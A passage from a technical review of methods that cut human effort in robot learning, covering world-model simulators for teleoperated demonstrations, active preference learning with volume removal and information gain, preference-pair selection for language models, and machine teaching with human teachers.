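| | Opening a microwave | Wiping a whiteboard | Flipping a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in 10 minutes, torque not felt | 21 | 8 | 14 |
| Demonstrations in 10 minutes, torque felt | 26 | 19 | 22 |
| Successes, original simulator without torque | 10 | 1 | 8 |
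| Successes, torque recorded but not felt | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Successes, torque recorded and felt | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| Successes, real demonstrations | 19 | 20 | 17 |

Across all tasks, the full system succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts, compared with 56 for real demonstrations and 19 for the original simulator. In the middle condition, the policy received torque readings that the operator couldn't feel, and the total rose only to 25. Every condition used 50 demonstrations, so the rest of the improvement comes from better demonstrations.

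According to Peng and colleagues, operators who can't feel the force sometimes press too lightly, so the eraser barely touches the board. They also press too hard, which sends the commanded position further behind the surface than it ever went in the play recordings, where the real board pushed back. The simulator has no data for such commands, so its video deteriorates. Resistance in the operator's hand keeps the commands within the range of the simulator's data.

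The feedback updates only ten times a second, so it doesn't convey sudden slips or impacts well. It can also mislead, because the same network generates the torque and the video, so an error in the box's position will make both wrong.

### Driving the simulator with a hand

In *RynnWorld-Teleop* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the operator controls the robot with hand movements alone. Trackers on the body and gloves on the hands record the operator's pose, and a program draws it as a skeleton with 21 joints per hand. The colour and thickness of the lines show how far each joint is from the camera, since a flat drawing wouldn't otherwise show whether a hand is reaching forward or pulling back. The simulator takes one image of the scene and this moving skeleton, and generates what the robot's camera would see. A separate calculation converts the operator's pose into 54 joint positions for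 the robot's two arms and hands.

The simulator first learned from about 105 million frames of first-person video of people using their hands, and then from 1,800 real robot episodes covering four tasks. When the team trained the simulator without the human video and added the resulting synthetic episodes to real ones, one policy's average success fell from 77% to 71%.

The table shows average success over the four tasks, with 35 attempts per task. The recoloured episodes are copies of real ones with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

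| Training episodes | Diffusion Policy | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 generated | 54.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 300 real | 78.6% | 82.9% | 77.1% |
| 300 real and 300 recoloured | 83.6% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 300 real and 300 generated | 84.3% | 89.3% | 86.4% |

Policies trained only on generated episodes worked fairly often on the real robot, but clearly less often than policies trained on real episodes. Adding generated episodes to real ones helped all three policies. Recolouring, which takes no human effort, achieved between 54% and 88% of the same gain. For the three policies, generated episodes led to one, three and six more successes than recolouring in 140 attempts. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods separately for each task and policy, generated episodes did better in seven comparisons, worse in one and equally well in four. They treat this as supporting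 evidence only ($p = 0.07$, two-sided).

The simulated episodes used to train these policies came from replaying hand movements recorded in real teleoperation sessions, not from people operating a robot inside the simulator. After every 81 frames, or about five seconds, the team restarted the video from the real camera image taken at that moment, which limited how much the simulator's errors could build up. So even the policies with no real episodes in their training data learned from actions that somebody had performed with a physical robot. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from generated images of real demonstrations, but not yet that people can produce useful demonstrations in the simulator without a robot.

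The published speed of 40 frames a second is for a faster, less accurate version of the simulator running on an expensive H100 processor, and it excludes the time needed to read the trackers and calculate the robot's joint positions.

### One simulator for a thousand tasks

*DreamFAR* (2026) presents a single simulator for more than 1,000 tasks, all on one type of two-armed robot. An operator controls the simulated robot in real time with a pair of mechanical control arms, at ten frames a second. The simulator works on several frames at once, so each action appears on screen after a delay. The published setting is 16 frames, which would mean a delay of 1.6 seconds if live sessions use it too. That delay would make it hard for an operator to correct a slipping grasp.

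The DreamFAR team also trained an enlarged version of Interactive World Simulator on a public dataset of about 131,000 episodes and 201 tasks. Its video blurred within ten seconds, while DreamFAR's stayed coherent for the full minute of the test. The claim that Interactive World Simulator stays stable for ten minutes therefore holds when it is trained on one task, but doesn't carry over to broad data.

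To test simulated demonstrations, the team fine-tuned the $\pi_0$ policy to put three bags of chips into a basket, using 75 real demonstrations, 75 simulated ones, or all 150. The policy trained on all 150 averaged 63% task progress, nearly twice as much as the one trained on only the real demonstrations.

That policy had twice as many demonstrations, though, so the gain could come from quantity alone. A fourth policy trained on 150 real demonstrations would have shown how useful a simulated demonstration is compared with a real one. A control using recoloured copies of the 75 real demonstrations would have taken less work, and was necessary given the RynnWorld-Teleop results. The team acknowledges that the study doesn't isolate the value of a simulated episode. Each policy also had only ten attempts. If progress means the share of bags in the basket, 63% is 19 bags out of 30.

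### A comparison between two simulators

*RynnWorld-Latent* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new simulator with RynnWorld-Teleop, which had learned from human hands and one type of robot. The new simulator learned from about 6,190 hours of video of people, many kinds of robot and programmed simulations. These sources have no common set of controls, so a network first encodes the change between two frames as a list of numbers, called a latent action, and the simulator learns to predict video from these latent actions. The team then adapted the simulator to two real robots and trained it to respond to the robots' actual commands.

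Operators controlled this simulator directly, and the team added the resulting episodes to real demonstrations for $\pi_{0.5}$. The team ran each policy 35 times on each task.

| Training data for $\pi_{0.5}$ | Placing a plate | Wiping a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 82.9% | 77.1% |
| Real and RynnWorld-Teleop | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Real and RynnWorld-Latent | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| RynnWorld-Latent only | 57.1% | 54.3% |

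The newer simulator beat the older one by two successes on the first task and three on the second, which could easily be chance. If the lead is real, it could come from the latent actions or from the much larger collection of video. The results with synthetic data alone are more informative. They were lower than those with real data on both of these tasks and on two more with a mobile robot, so in this setting simulated demonstrations are a supplement to real ones.

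The same study also generated robot data without an operator. It took existing videos of people, replaced the human hands in the first frame with a robot's, and generated the rest from the latent actions in the original video. This produced about 800 hours of synthetic robot data. Training $\pi_{0.5}$ on this data before the real demonstrations led to higher success on all four tasks than adding teleoperated episodes did. For $\pi_0$, the teleoperated episodes were better on three of the four tasks. The two methods used very different amounts of data and computation, so these results don't settle which is better, but they suggest that generating data without an operator can compete with live operation. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a growing group of methods that generate demonstrations with video models to avoid human-supervised collection altogether.

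### How false contacts and objects get into demonstrations

Suppose the simulated fingers close just beside a mug's handle, and the mug rises anyway. The operator may not notice, and once the task is finished, the miss is recorded as a successful grasp. A policy trained on that recording will close the real fingers in the same place and fail to lift the mug. An operator working quickly could even get used to whatever grip works in the simulator.

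Simulators trained on few failures are especially prone to this. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, notes that a simulator trained only on successful demonstrations may not learn what happens when things go wrong or how to recover. DreamFAR was trained mostly on successes, and its team warns that it may overestimate how well a policy works. In one test of folding a T-shirt, the simulated robot reached every stage 5 to 10 seconds before the real one. Play recordings partly remedy this problem. HapticWorld's included boxes pivoted halfway and then released, and wipes that missed the board.

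Objects can also vanish or change when they go out of view. In a DreamFAR test, a robot put condiment bottles into a bin, then looked away and back. A version without long-term memory showed an empty bin, and a version that stored frames at fixed intervals showed the wrong bottles. If the bin kept emptying, an operator would keep demonstrating how to place a bottle in an empty bin, and the policy would get no practice at fitting one in beside the others. The full system stores a frame whenever it predicts that the robot has made or broken contact with an object, since that is when the scene usually changes. It retrieves the frame when the arm returns to a similar position, and in the published example it showed the right bottles.

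With the two RynnWorld systems, the video also may not match the recorded actions. The joint positions are calculated from the operator's pose, while a separate network generates the video. If the generated hand touches the plate 2 cm to the left of where those joint positions would put the real hand, the policy learns to miss by 2 cm. Running the recorded actions on the real robot and comparing the two videos would reveal such errors. RynnWorld-Teleop describes this as the most informative experiment it still lacks.

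The RynnWorld-Latent team filters out synthetic episodes with impossible joint positions, jerky motion, poor images or implausible contact, but acknowledges that filtering can't guarantee physical consistency. DROPJ has an additional safeguard because people review the clips afterwards and can skip any that make no sense. A demonstration, by contrast, goes straight into training unless the operator or a filter rejects it.

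All five teams also tested their policies on real robots. This is the most convincing check, but it finds errors only after someone has collected the data. Several teams compared policies' scores inside the simulator with their scores outside it. For Interactive World Simulator, the two sets of scores correlated strongly on each of four tasks. For HapticWorld, they differed by at most three successes in 20. For DreamFAR, the correlation was 0.71 across six pairs of scores, but with so few pairs, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

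### What it saves, and what it costs first

A simulated demonstration doesn't require the robot, the scene resets instantly, and pressing too hard breaks nothing. But someone has to use a real robot to make the recordings that train the simulator, and play recordings deliberately include pushing and dropping things.

| System | Recordings from real robots | Processor time to train the simulator |
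|---|---|---|
| Interactive World Simulator | About 600 episodes per task, taking 6 hours | 18 hours |
| HapticWorld | 550 episodes per task, with about 3 hours of movement | 384 hours |
| RynnWorld-Teleop | 1,800 episodes over four tasks | Not comparable |
| RynnWorld-Latent | 3,850 episodes over six tasks, plus existing robot datasets | Not comparable |
| DreamFAR | A large company dataset covering over 1,000 tasks | About 37,000 hours |

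An operator still has to spend time performing every demonstration from start to finish. At the measured pace, 50 demonstrations in HapticWorld took 19 to 26 minutes per task. That is quick, but Peng and colleagues compared it only with the same simulator without force feedback, not with a real robot. Zhao and colleagues haven't measured what fraction of live attempts in RynnWorld-Teleop produce a usable episode.

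A rough calculation shows when a simulator would pay for itself in human time. Let $P$ be the time spent on play recordings, $t_r$ the time for one real demonstration including the reset, and $t_s$ the time for one simulated demonstration. The simulator saves time once the number of demonstrations exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{P}{t_r - t_s}.$$

Interactive World Simulator used 600 episodes collected in six hours, or one every 36 seconds, of which 20 seconds were movement. If real demonstrations went at the same pace and the simulator saved only the other 16 seconds of each, the break-even number of demonstrations, $N^*$, would be $21{,}600/16 = 1{,}350$. Counting only robot time, it would be 600. The policies in the experiment used 100 demonstrations, which would have taken about an hour to collect on the real robot, while the simulator needed six hours of play.

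The result depends heavily on how long a reset takes. If someone needed two extra minutes to rearrange the table after each attempt, the simulator would save 136 seconds per demonstration instead of 16, and $N^*$ would fall to about 159. Testing policies in the simulator also saves time, because each simulated trial can replace a real one that needs a reset. Wang and colleagues used their simulator to compare policies at several stages of training.

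Sharing a simulator spreads the cost further. Zhao and colleagues describe the benefit of RynnWorld-Teleop as "amortization rather than elimination", since one set of recordings can serve several policies and edited scenes. They have shown that when they edit the first image to include objects absent from the training data, the simulator can generate plausible video of them, but they haven't trained a policy on such video and tested it on the real objects. The DreamFAR team is releasing its trained simulator, so another laboratory with the same type of robot could start teleoperating in it without recording any play, provided its task resembles those in the training data.

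## Active preference learning and how many answers it saves

In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses pairs of clips to show a person, who picks the better clip in each pair. This takes no skill with the controls, unlike taking over a car or teleoperating a robot arm. Researchers hope that a few well-chosen comparisons will teach a reward model as much as many random ones. In experiments with simulated cars, robots and language models, choosing the comparisons this way has saved anywhere from none to about five sixths of the answers.

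### A belief over reward weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed an influential version for a driving simulator with known rules. In methods of this kind, the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists measurements that a designer considers relevant, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and $\omega$ holds one weight for each. The algorithm therefore has to learn only a handful of numbers, far fewer than a neural reward model contains.

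The algorithm keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the weights a person might have. After the person gives answer $q$ to question $Q$, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\omega \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, \omega)\, P(\omega).$$

The factor $P(q \mid Q, \omega)$ is the probability that someone with weights $\omega$ would give answer $q$ to query $Q$. It can be computed with the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance. If a person prefers a slow drive to a fast one, weights that reward speed become less probable.

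To choose the next question, the algorithm searches for two trajectories that obey the simulator's physics, much as ReQueST later did with a learned simulator and four acquisition functions. Its criterion is volume removal. Suppose the algorithm multiplies each weight vector's probability by $P(q \mid Q,\omega)$ but doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1. The total falls from 1 to $\bar P(q)$, the average chance of that answer under the current belief, so the answer has removed a volume of $1 - \bar P(q)$. The expected volume removed is

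$$\sum_q \bar P(q)\,\big(1-\bar P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2.$$

With two possible answers, this is largest, at 0.5, when the algorithm considers both equally likely.

In the driving simulator, the method found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't synthesise new trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on how many questions the method needs and tested it in a user study.

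### Sixteen reward functions

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of answers needed to identify a person's reward function. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If a person is equally likely to have any of sixteen reward functions, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so the person has to give at least four answers. Four are enough if each answer rules out half of the remaining functions and the person never makes a mistake.

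Mistakes make each answer less informative. The information gain that MoP-RL uses to pick its pairs, $H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}[H(q \mid \omega, Q)]$, shows by how much. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's reward function. Suppose half the functions favour the first clip, half favour the second, and the person picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. The first term is 1 bit. The second is

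$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47,$$

so the answer is worth about 0.53 bits. Seven such answers provide at most 3.7 bits, which is less than the four required, and even eight don't guarantee certainty. If one answer in ten is a coin toss, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, only 5% are wrong and each is worth about 0.71 bits.

How much an algorithm saves by choosing the questions depends on how informative random questions would be. Suppose the sixteen functions differ only in how large a gap the person wants between cars, and each question effectively asks whether the person wants more than a certain gap. Asking the fifteen possible questions in random order takes about ten error-free answers on average to find the right function, but only four are needed if each question splits the remaining functions in half. Now suppose each random question assigns every function to one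 answer or the other by a coin toss. Most questions then split the functions fairly evenly, and random selection takes about 5.3 answers, so careful selection saves only about one.

Demonstrations can also reduce the number of questions. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) use them to narrow down the possible reward functions before the first comparison. In the example, a demonstration that ruled out twelve of the sixteen functions would leave four, which take at least two questions to tell apart. Because the comparisons refine what the robot learned from the demonstrations, a clumsy demonstration does less damage than if the robot learned from demonstrations alone. The team tested the method on a real robot arm with 15 participants.

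### Why volume removal can pick questions people cannot answer

A household robot might have to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's preference. Volume removal looks for a question that splits this range in half, so the robot might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would be very informative if the user could see the difference between these speeds, but people can't.

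Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), who use this example in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the problem is built into the criterion. A person shown two identical trajectories picks each with a probability of 50%, whatever their reward function is. The expected volume removed is therefore 0.5, the highest possible score, even though the answer carries no information.

The table compares volume removal with information gain for some invented questions about the sixteen reward functions.

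| What the reward functions predict | Expected volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 give the first clip a 50% chance | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 give it 55% and 8 give it 45% | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 8 give it 90% and 8 give it 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 4 are certain of the first clip and 12 of the second | 0.375 | 0.81 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score and ranks them above the last one, which is the most informative. It uses only the average prediction, so it treats a question the person can't answer the same as one whose answer the algorithm can't predict. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so identical clips score zero. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

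Bıyık and colleagues explain why volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier studies. Its optimiser often missed the best-scoring question and returned one that scored well compared with similar questions. These local optima could be more informative than the pair of identical clips a perfect optimiser might have returned.

### What people made of the easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments: a simple mathematical system, driving near another car, tossing an object into baskets and reaching between obstacles with a robot arm. They generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories with random actions and used each criterion to choose questions from this pool. Across 100 randomly generated reward functions, learning was faster with information gain in every environment. The simulated users also gave far fewer wrong answers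 to information gain questions than to volume removal questions, and slightly fewer than to random ones.

An "About Equal" option helped both volume removal and information gain. Bıyık and colleagues set the simulated user's minimum noticeable difference to 1 on the reward scale. When two clips are equally good, the user picks each one 27% of the time and "About Equal" 46% of the time. When one clip is better by 3, the user picks it 88% of the time. With this option, a pair of identical clips is no longer the best question under volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

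In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the clips apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing. Afterwards, they preferred the driving and tossing behaviour learned from the information-gain questions ($p < 0.05$).

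These are good reasons to choose information gain over volume removal, but they don't show how many answers either criterion saves, because the user study didn't compare them with random questions. Participants also ranked the features by importance before starting, which encouraged consistent answers. Someone who hadn't thought about their priorities might find even the easier questions harder.

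The same paper gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question has a penalty, such as for the time it takes, and the algorithm stops when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Suppose only two equally likely reward functions remain, 10% of answers are wrong and each question has a penalty of 0.1 bits. The first answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits and the second 0.21. If those two agree, a third is expected to provide only 0.03, so the algorithm stops. If they disagree, the two reward functions are equally likely again, so it asks another question. The rule is optimal in the paper's model, but someone first has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time.

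### Disagreement between neural reward models

These calculations need a good estimate of the belief, which is feasible for a few weights but much harder for a neural network that judges video. Christiano and colleagues approximated the belief with an ensemble of three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs for which the models' predicted preferences varied most. With this system, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour.

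Their ablation study, which removed one component of the system at a time, gives little reason to credit disagreement for this. They replaced the pairs chosen by disagreement with random ones, using 700 scripted answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, the random pairs led to better performance. Christiano and colleagues call their measure a crude approximation, and three networks can give only a rough idea of what a reward model has yet to learn.

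Collecting comparisons throughout training was more important. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, the agent later reached situations that nobody had judged. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on indefinitely. New comparisons expose such mistakes, even when the program picks the clips at random, because they show people what the current agent does.

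Human answers were usually between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, depending on the robotics task. If they are half as useful, a person has to answer twice as many questions, which could easily cancel out the savings from choosing questions better.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for studying such choices. Its simulated teachers can make mistakes, skip questions, call two clips equal or pay more attention to the end of a clip. The researchers trained PEBBLE on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, using several ways of choosing questions and running each version ten times. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of one model's prediction worked better than random selection. Selecting pairs to cover as many different kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than random selection, and it was slower.

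The uncertain pairs did better even though the simulated teacher called more of them equal. This may not conflict with the advice to ask easy questions, because a simulated teacher calls clips equal only when their true rewards are close, while a person who does so may be guessing or may have missed the difference. In other tests, PEBBLE and an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues often performed poorly when 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong. Asking harder questions to save time is therefore risky if they cause more mistakes.

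Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary by task. The measure of uncertainty also matters. In robot-arm tests by Yang and colleagues, disagreement about long-term value was the only measure that beat random choice.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from people with different preferences, repeated the comparison on a simulated running robot. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest improvement over uniform sampling. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered significantly more than which segments the algorithm chose. But as with the longer clips of Christiano and colleagues, fewer queries may not save much human time.

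### Choosing answers to train language models

Language models are now the largest test of active preference learning, because companies train them on many thousands of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports the most impressive recent savings. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write an answer. An ensemble of small reward networks predicts how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is, and a selection rule chooses two answers to compare. A large language model then judges the two answers, so these experiments don't directly measure savings in human answers.

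The best new rules are designed to select pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin, given the uncertainty in both predictions. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from its range of plausible values. It pairs the highest-scoring answer in one draw with the lowest-scoring answer in another.

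The researchers used the chosen pairs to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

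| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| One large and one small model, with no judge | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least five sixths. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

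Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random choice for fine-tuning and not clearly better for reward models. This is probably because the preferred answer in such a pair is often hardly better than the rejected one. When the gap in quality is large, the network that selects the pair may already predict the judgement correctly, so the label may add little to a reward model, but the language model can still learn a lot from the contrast between the answers.

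The last row of the table makes it difficult to credit this gain to better questions. The method in that row always treats a large model's answer as better than a small one's, so it needs no judgements. It fine-tuned the language model slightly better than DRTS did. This suggests that much of the improvement in fine-tuning came from showing the model very good and very bad answers, and that the judge's opinion added little. But the same method was by far the worst for training a reward model, and did much worse with two other fine-tuning algorithms. A reward model needs real judgements of varied answers to learn what people prefer more generally.

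*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in a setting closer to training an agent on its own behaviour. The language model being trained produced all the candidate answers. The active method picked the prompts for which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in predicted reward. Random selection used the same number of judgements. The judges were again models, including several versions of GPT-5.

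Active selection did not consistently beat random selection on win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each round of selecting, judging and training also took about 20 times as long. With one small model, random selection sometimes severely reduced general ability, and active selection prevented this. The benefit was much smaller with the other models and didn't lead to higher win rates.

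The two studies probably differ largely because of their candidate answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used answers from 30 models of very different quality, so a rule that selects pairs with wide quality gaps had many to choose from. Oh and colleagues used several answers from a single model, which are likely to be more alike. They suggest that such answers are already so relevant to the model's training that random pairs work well. They tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out savings with other methods or much larger models.

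### When the savings appear and when they vanish

Choosing which questions to ask saves the most answers when typical random pairs are uninformative and the algorithm can recognise better ones. Both conditions are likely to hold in Sadigh and colleagues' setting, which has a few meaningful features and a simulator that can generate almost any drive. The first is less likely to hold when the candidates are already varied and relevant, and the second when a large neural network's uncertainty poorly predicts its mistakes.

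Pace and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs of recordings instead of random ones saved 34% to 42% of the answers in three environments, but only 6% in the small Star problem. A script gave the answers, so these figures don't include any extra mistakes people might make on uncertain pairs.

The savings can also depend on how much the reward model has already learned, so an algorithm that starts choosing comparisons too early or too late may save very little. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on recordings of a simulated runner moving at random. Training began with a set of random comparisons, and each later round added ten more, chosen either at random or by ensemble disagreement. After 50 initial comparisons, choosing by disagreement led to a score of 41.6, compared with 34.2 for choosing at random. The advantage was smaller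 after 25, probably because the ensemble hadn't learned enough for its disagreement to identify useful comparisons. It was also smaller after 100, when the random comparisons had already produced a good reward model.

Theory may eventually help predict which problems are worth the effort of selecting response pairs carefully. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers what it describes as the first guarantee for selecting pairs that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. Earlier guarantees mainly covered the worst case, so they are little help in judging whether an easy problem needs careful selection.

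Even a real reduction in answers can cost more time than it saves if the person has to wait for each question. If random selection needs $N_r$ answers, active selection needs $N_a$, and each answer takes $t$ seconds, active selection saves time only if choosing a question takes less than

$$t\left(\frac{N_r}{N_a} - 1\right)$$

seconds. At the 7.09 seconds per preference that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, the reduction from 105 answers to 66 in the grid of Pace and colleagues allows about 4.2 seconds for choosing each question. Ranking existing clips with a small ensemble could easily be that fast, but ReQueST's search took more than three minutes per trajectory. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore choose several questions at once, accepting that the person may have to answer a few more in exchange for less waiting.

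## When a person chooses better trajectories than an algorithm, and when not

An algorithm that chooses its own questions has to discover what a person wants, which the person often already knows. The theory of teaching is about how few examples a learner needs when someone who knows the answer picks them.

Suppose a car has to learn how far before a hairpin it must start braking. The true minimum is 37 metres, within a possible range of 0 to 100, and a person labels clips of the car braking at different distances "safe" or "unsafe". As in Wang and Dughmi's threshold problem, finding the minimum to within a metre takes about seven labels with bisection and on the order of a hundred with randomly chosen clips. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two clips, an unsafe one at 36.5 metres and a safe one at 37.5. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use the same kind of example in *An Overview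 of Machine Teaching* and point out that the number of examples the teacher needs doesn't grow with precision. Getting within a millimetre would take 17 labels with bisection but still only two clips from the teacher.

### What the teacher has to know

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a measure called the teaching dimension. For a class $C$ of possible rules, it is the number of labelled examples that a perfect teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class:

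$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal T(c)} |T|,$$

where $\mathcal T(c)$ contains every set of examples that fits rule $c$ and no other rule in $C$. For braking distances the teaching dimension is 2.

A teacher who already knows the answer can point out a hazard with few labels, but may need many to show that there is none. Suppose a map has 100 squares and at most one is dangerous. If there is a dangerous square, a single label shows the learner where it is. If there is none, the teacher has to label all 100 squares, because the learner can't rule out a square that hasn't been labelled.

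Goldman and Kearns's teacher needs to know which rules the learner considers and that it will always choose one that fits every example, but not how its algorithm works. Without that guarantee, the details of the algorithm matter. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that fits a line $y = \theta x$. If the true slope is 2, the point $(1, 2)$ is enough to teach a learner that always fits its examples exactly. But many algorithms are designed to shrink their estimates towards zero, and with a shrinkage setting of 0.5 this learner would settle on a slope of 1.33. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to show it the false point $(1, 3)$.

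A neural reward model can represent a vast range of functions, and it may not fit every answer. The person driving in the simulator knows the safe braking distance but can hardly predict what the network will learn from two clips. Going from a hundred labels to two is therefore the largest reduction a teacher could achieve in this example, and a real driver will probably achieve a smaller one.

### Teaching a reward by demonstration

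Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function from a person's demonstrations, on the assumption that the person is acting well. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, applied the theory of teaching to it. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $a$ must be at least as good as any alternative $b$:

$$w^{\top}\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0.$$

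Here $w$ is the vector of reward weights, and $\mu(s,a)$ gives the amount of each feature the teacher can expect to encounter after taking action $a$. Each inequality rules out some weights, and the inequalities from a good demonstration rule out many.

For example, a robot might have to learn how much more battery it uses on dark ground than on light ground. If the teacher crosses 3 light squares to avoid 2 dark ones, a dark square must use at least 1.5 times as much battery as a light one. A detour of 19 light squares around 2 dark ones raises that minimum to 9.5 times. If the teacher then crosses 2 dark squares to avoid 21 light ones, the ratio is at most 10.5. The last two walks place the ratio between 9.5 and 10.5, much as the two braking clips set limits on the distance.

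Cakmak and Lopes wrote a program that chose demonstrations in this way for four small navigation tasks. When the demonstrations started from random places instead, the learner needed about 16 times as many in two tasks and 8 times as many in the other two, even though every demonstration was a perfect route.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this program often stopped too early. Their own program works out every inequality that the teacher's behaviour implies, discards the redundant ones, and picks demonstrations until they cover the rest. On 20 random grids, it picked 17 demonstrated steps on average, and the learner then took the wrong action in 0.7% of states. With the older program at its most thorough setting, which picked 8 steps, the learner took the wrong action in 19% of states. The older program also took nearly three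 hours to run, while theirs took one second.

Brown and Niekum also used their program's choices as a benchmark for active learning on 100 more grids. An algorithm that queried the states where it was most uncertain eventually did no better than one that chose states at random. Another queried the state where acting on its best guess could plausibly lose the most reward, and it came close to the program, which had been given the answer. This is a strong result for active learning, although the grids were small, the algorithm was given the relevant features, and the answers to its queries contained no mistakes.

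### What untrained people choose

People try to be informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) found that people act differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it, and that standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learn better from the teaching. But the trajectories people choose are usually far from the most informative ones.

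Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects it could pick up with one hand. Each person first arranged photographs of objects in order, from impossible to easy to grasp, so the two photographs on either side of their own dividing line between graspable and not graspable would have been enough to teach the robot. Nobody started near that line, and twenty people began with the most graspable object. People showed about eight objects on average. When asked why, most said they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

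Khan and colleagues argue that choosing extreme examples may be sensible if the learner could be attending to the wrong feature. Suppose the two braking clips also differ in brightness, by a third of the possible range. Clips at 36.5 and 37.5 metres leave 1% of the braking range in doubt and 33% of the brightness range. A learner that picks at random among the rules that fit would pick one about brightness 97% of the time. With clips at 0 and 100 metres, it would do so only 25% of the time. A driver in a simulator can do better by restarting from the same point on the same bend and varying only the moment the car brakes.

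The most thorough evidence on whether people can learn to choose better comes from Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. In their main experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, might need raised outer brows and a turned-down mouth, while the other 14 features don't matter. Four examples are enough to teach this:

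1. Show an angry face.
2. Show another angry face in which all 14 irrelevant features are different.
3. Change only the brows, so that the face is no longer angry.
4. Restore the brows and change only the mouth.

Half of the participants received instructions like these. The other half were told only to teach well with few examples, and could win extra pay for doing so.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
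|---|---|---|
| Gave enough examples to identify the face type | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Faces the robot could classify after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The guidance also shortened the sessions, but nearly half of the guided participants still failed to identify the face type. They often succeeded with the positive examples but lost track of which features they had already changed in the negative ones.

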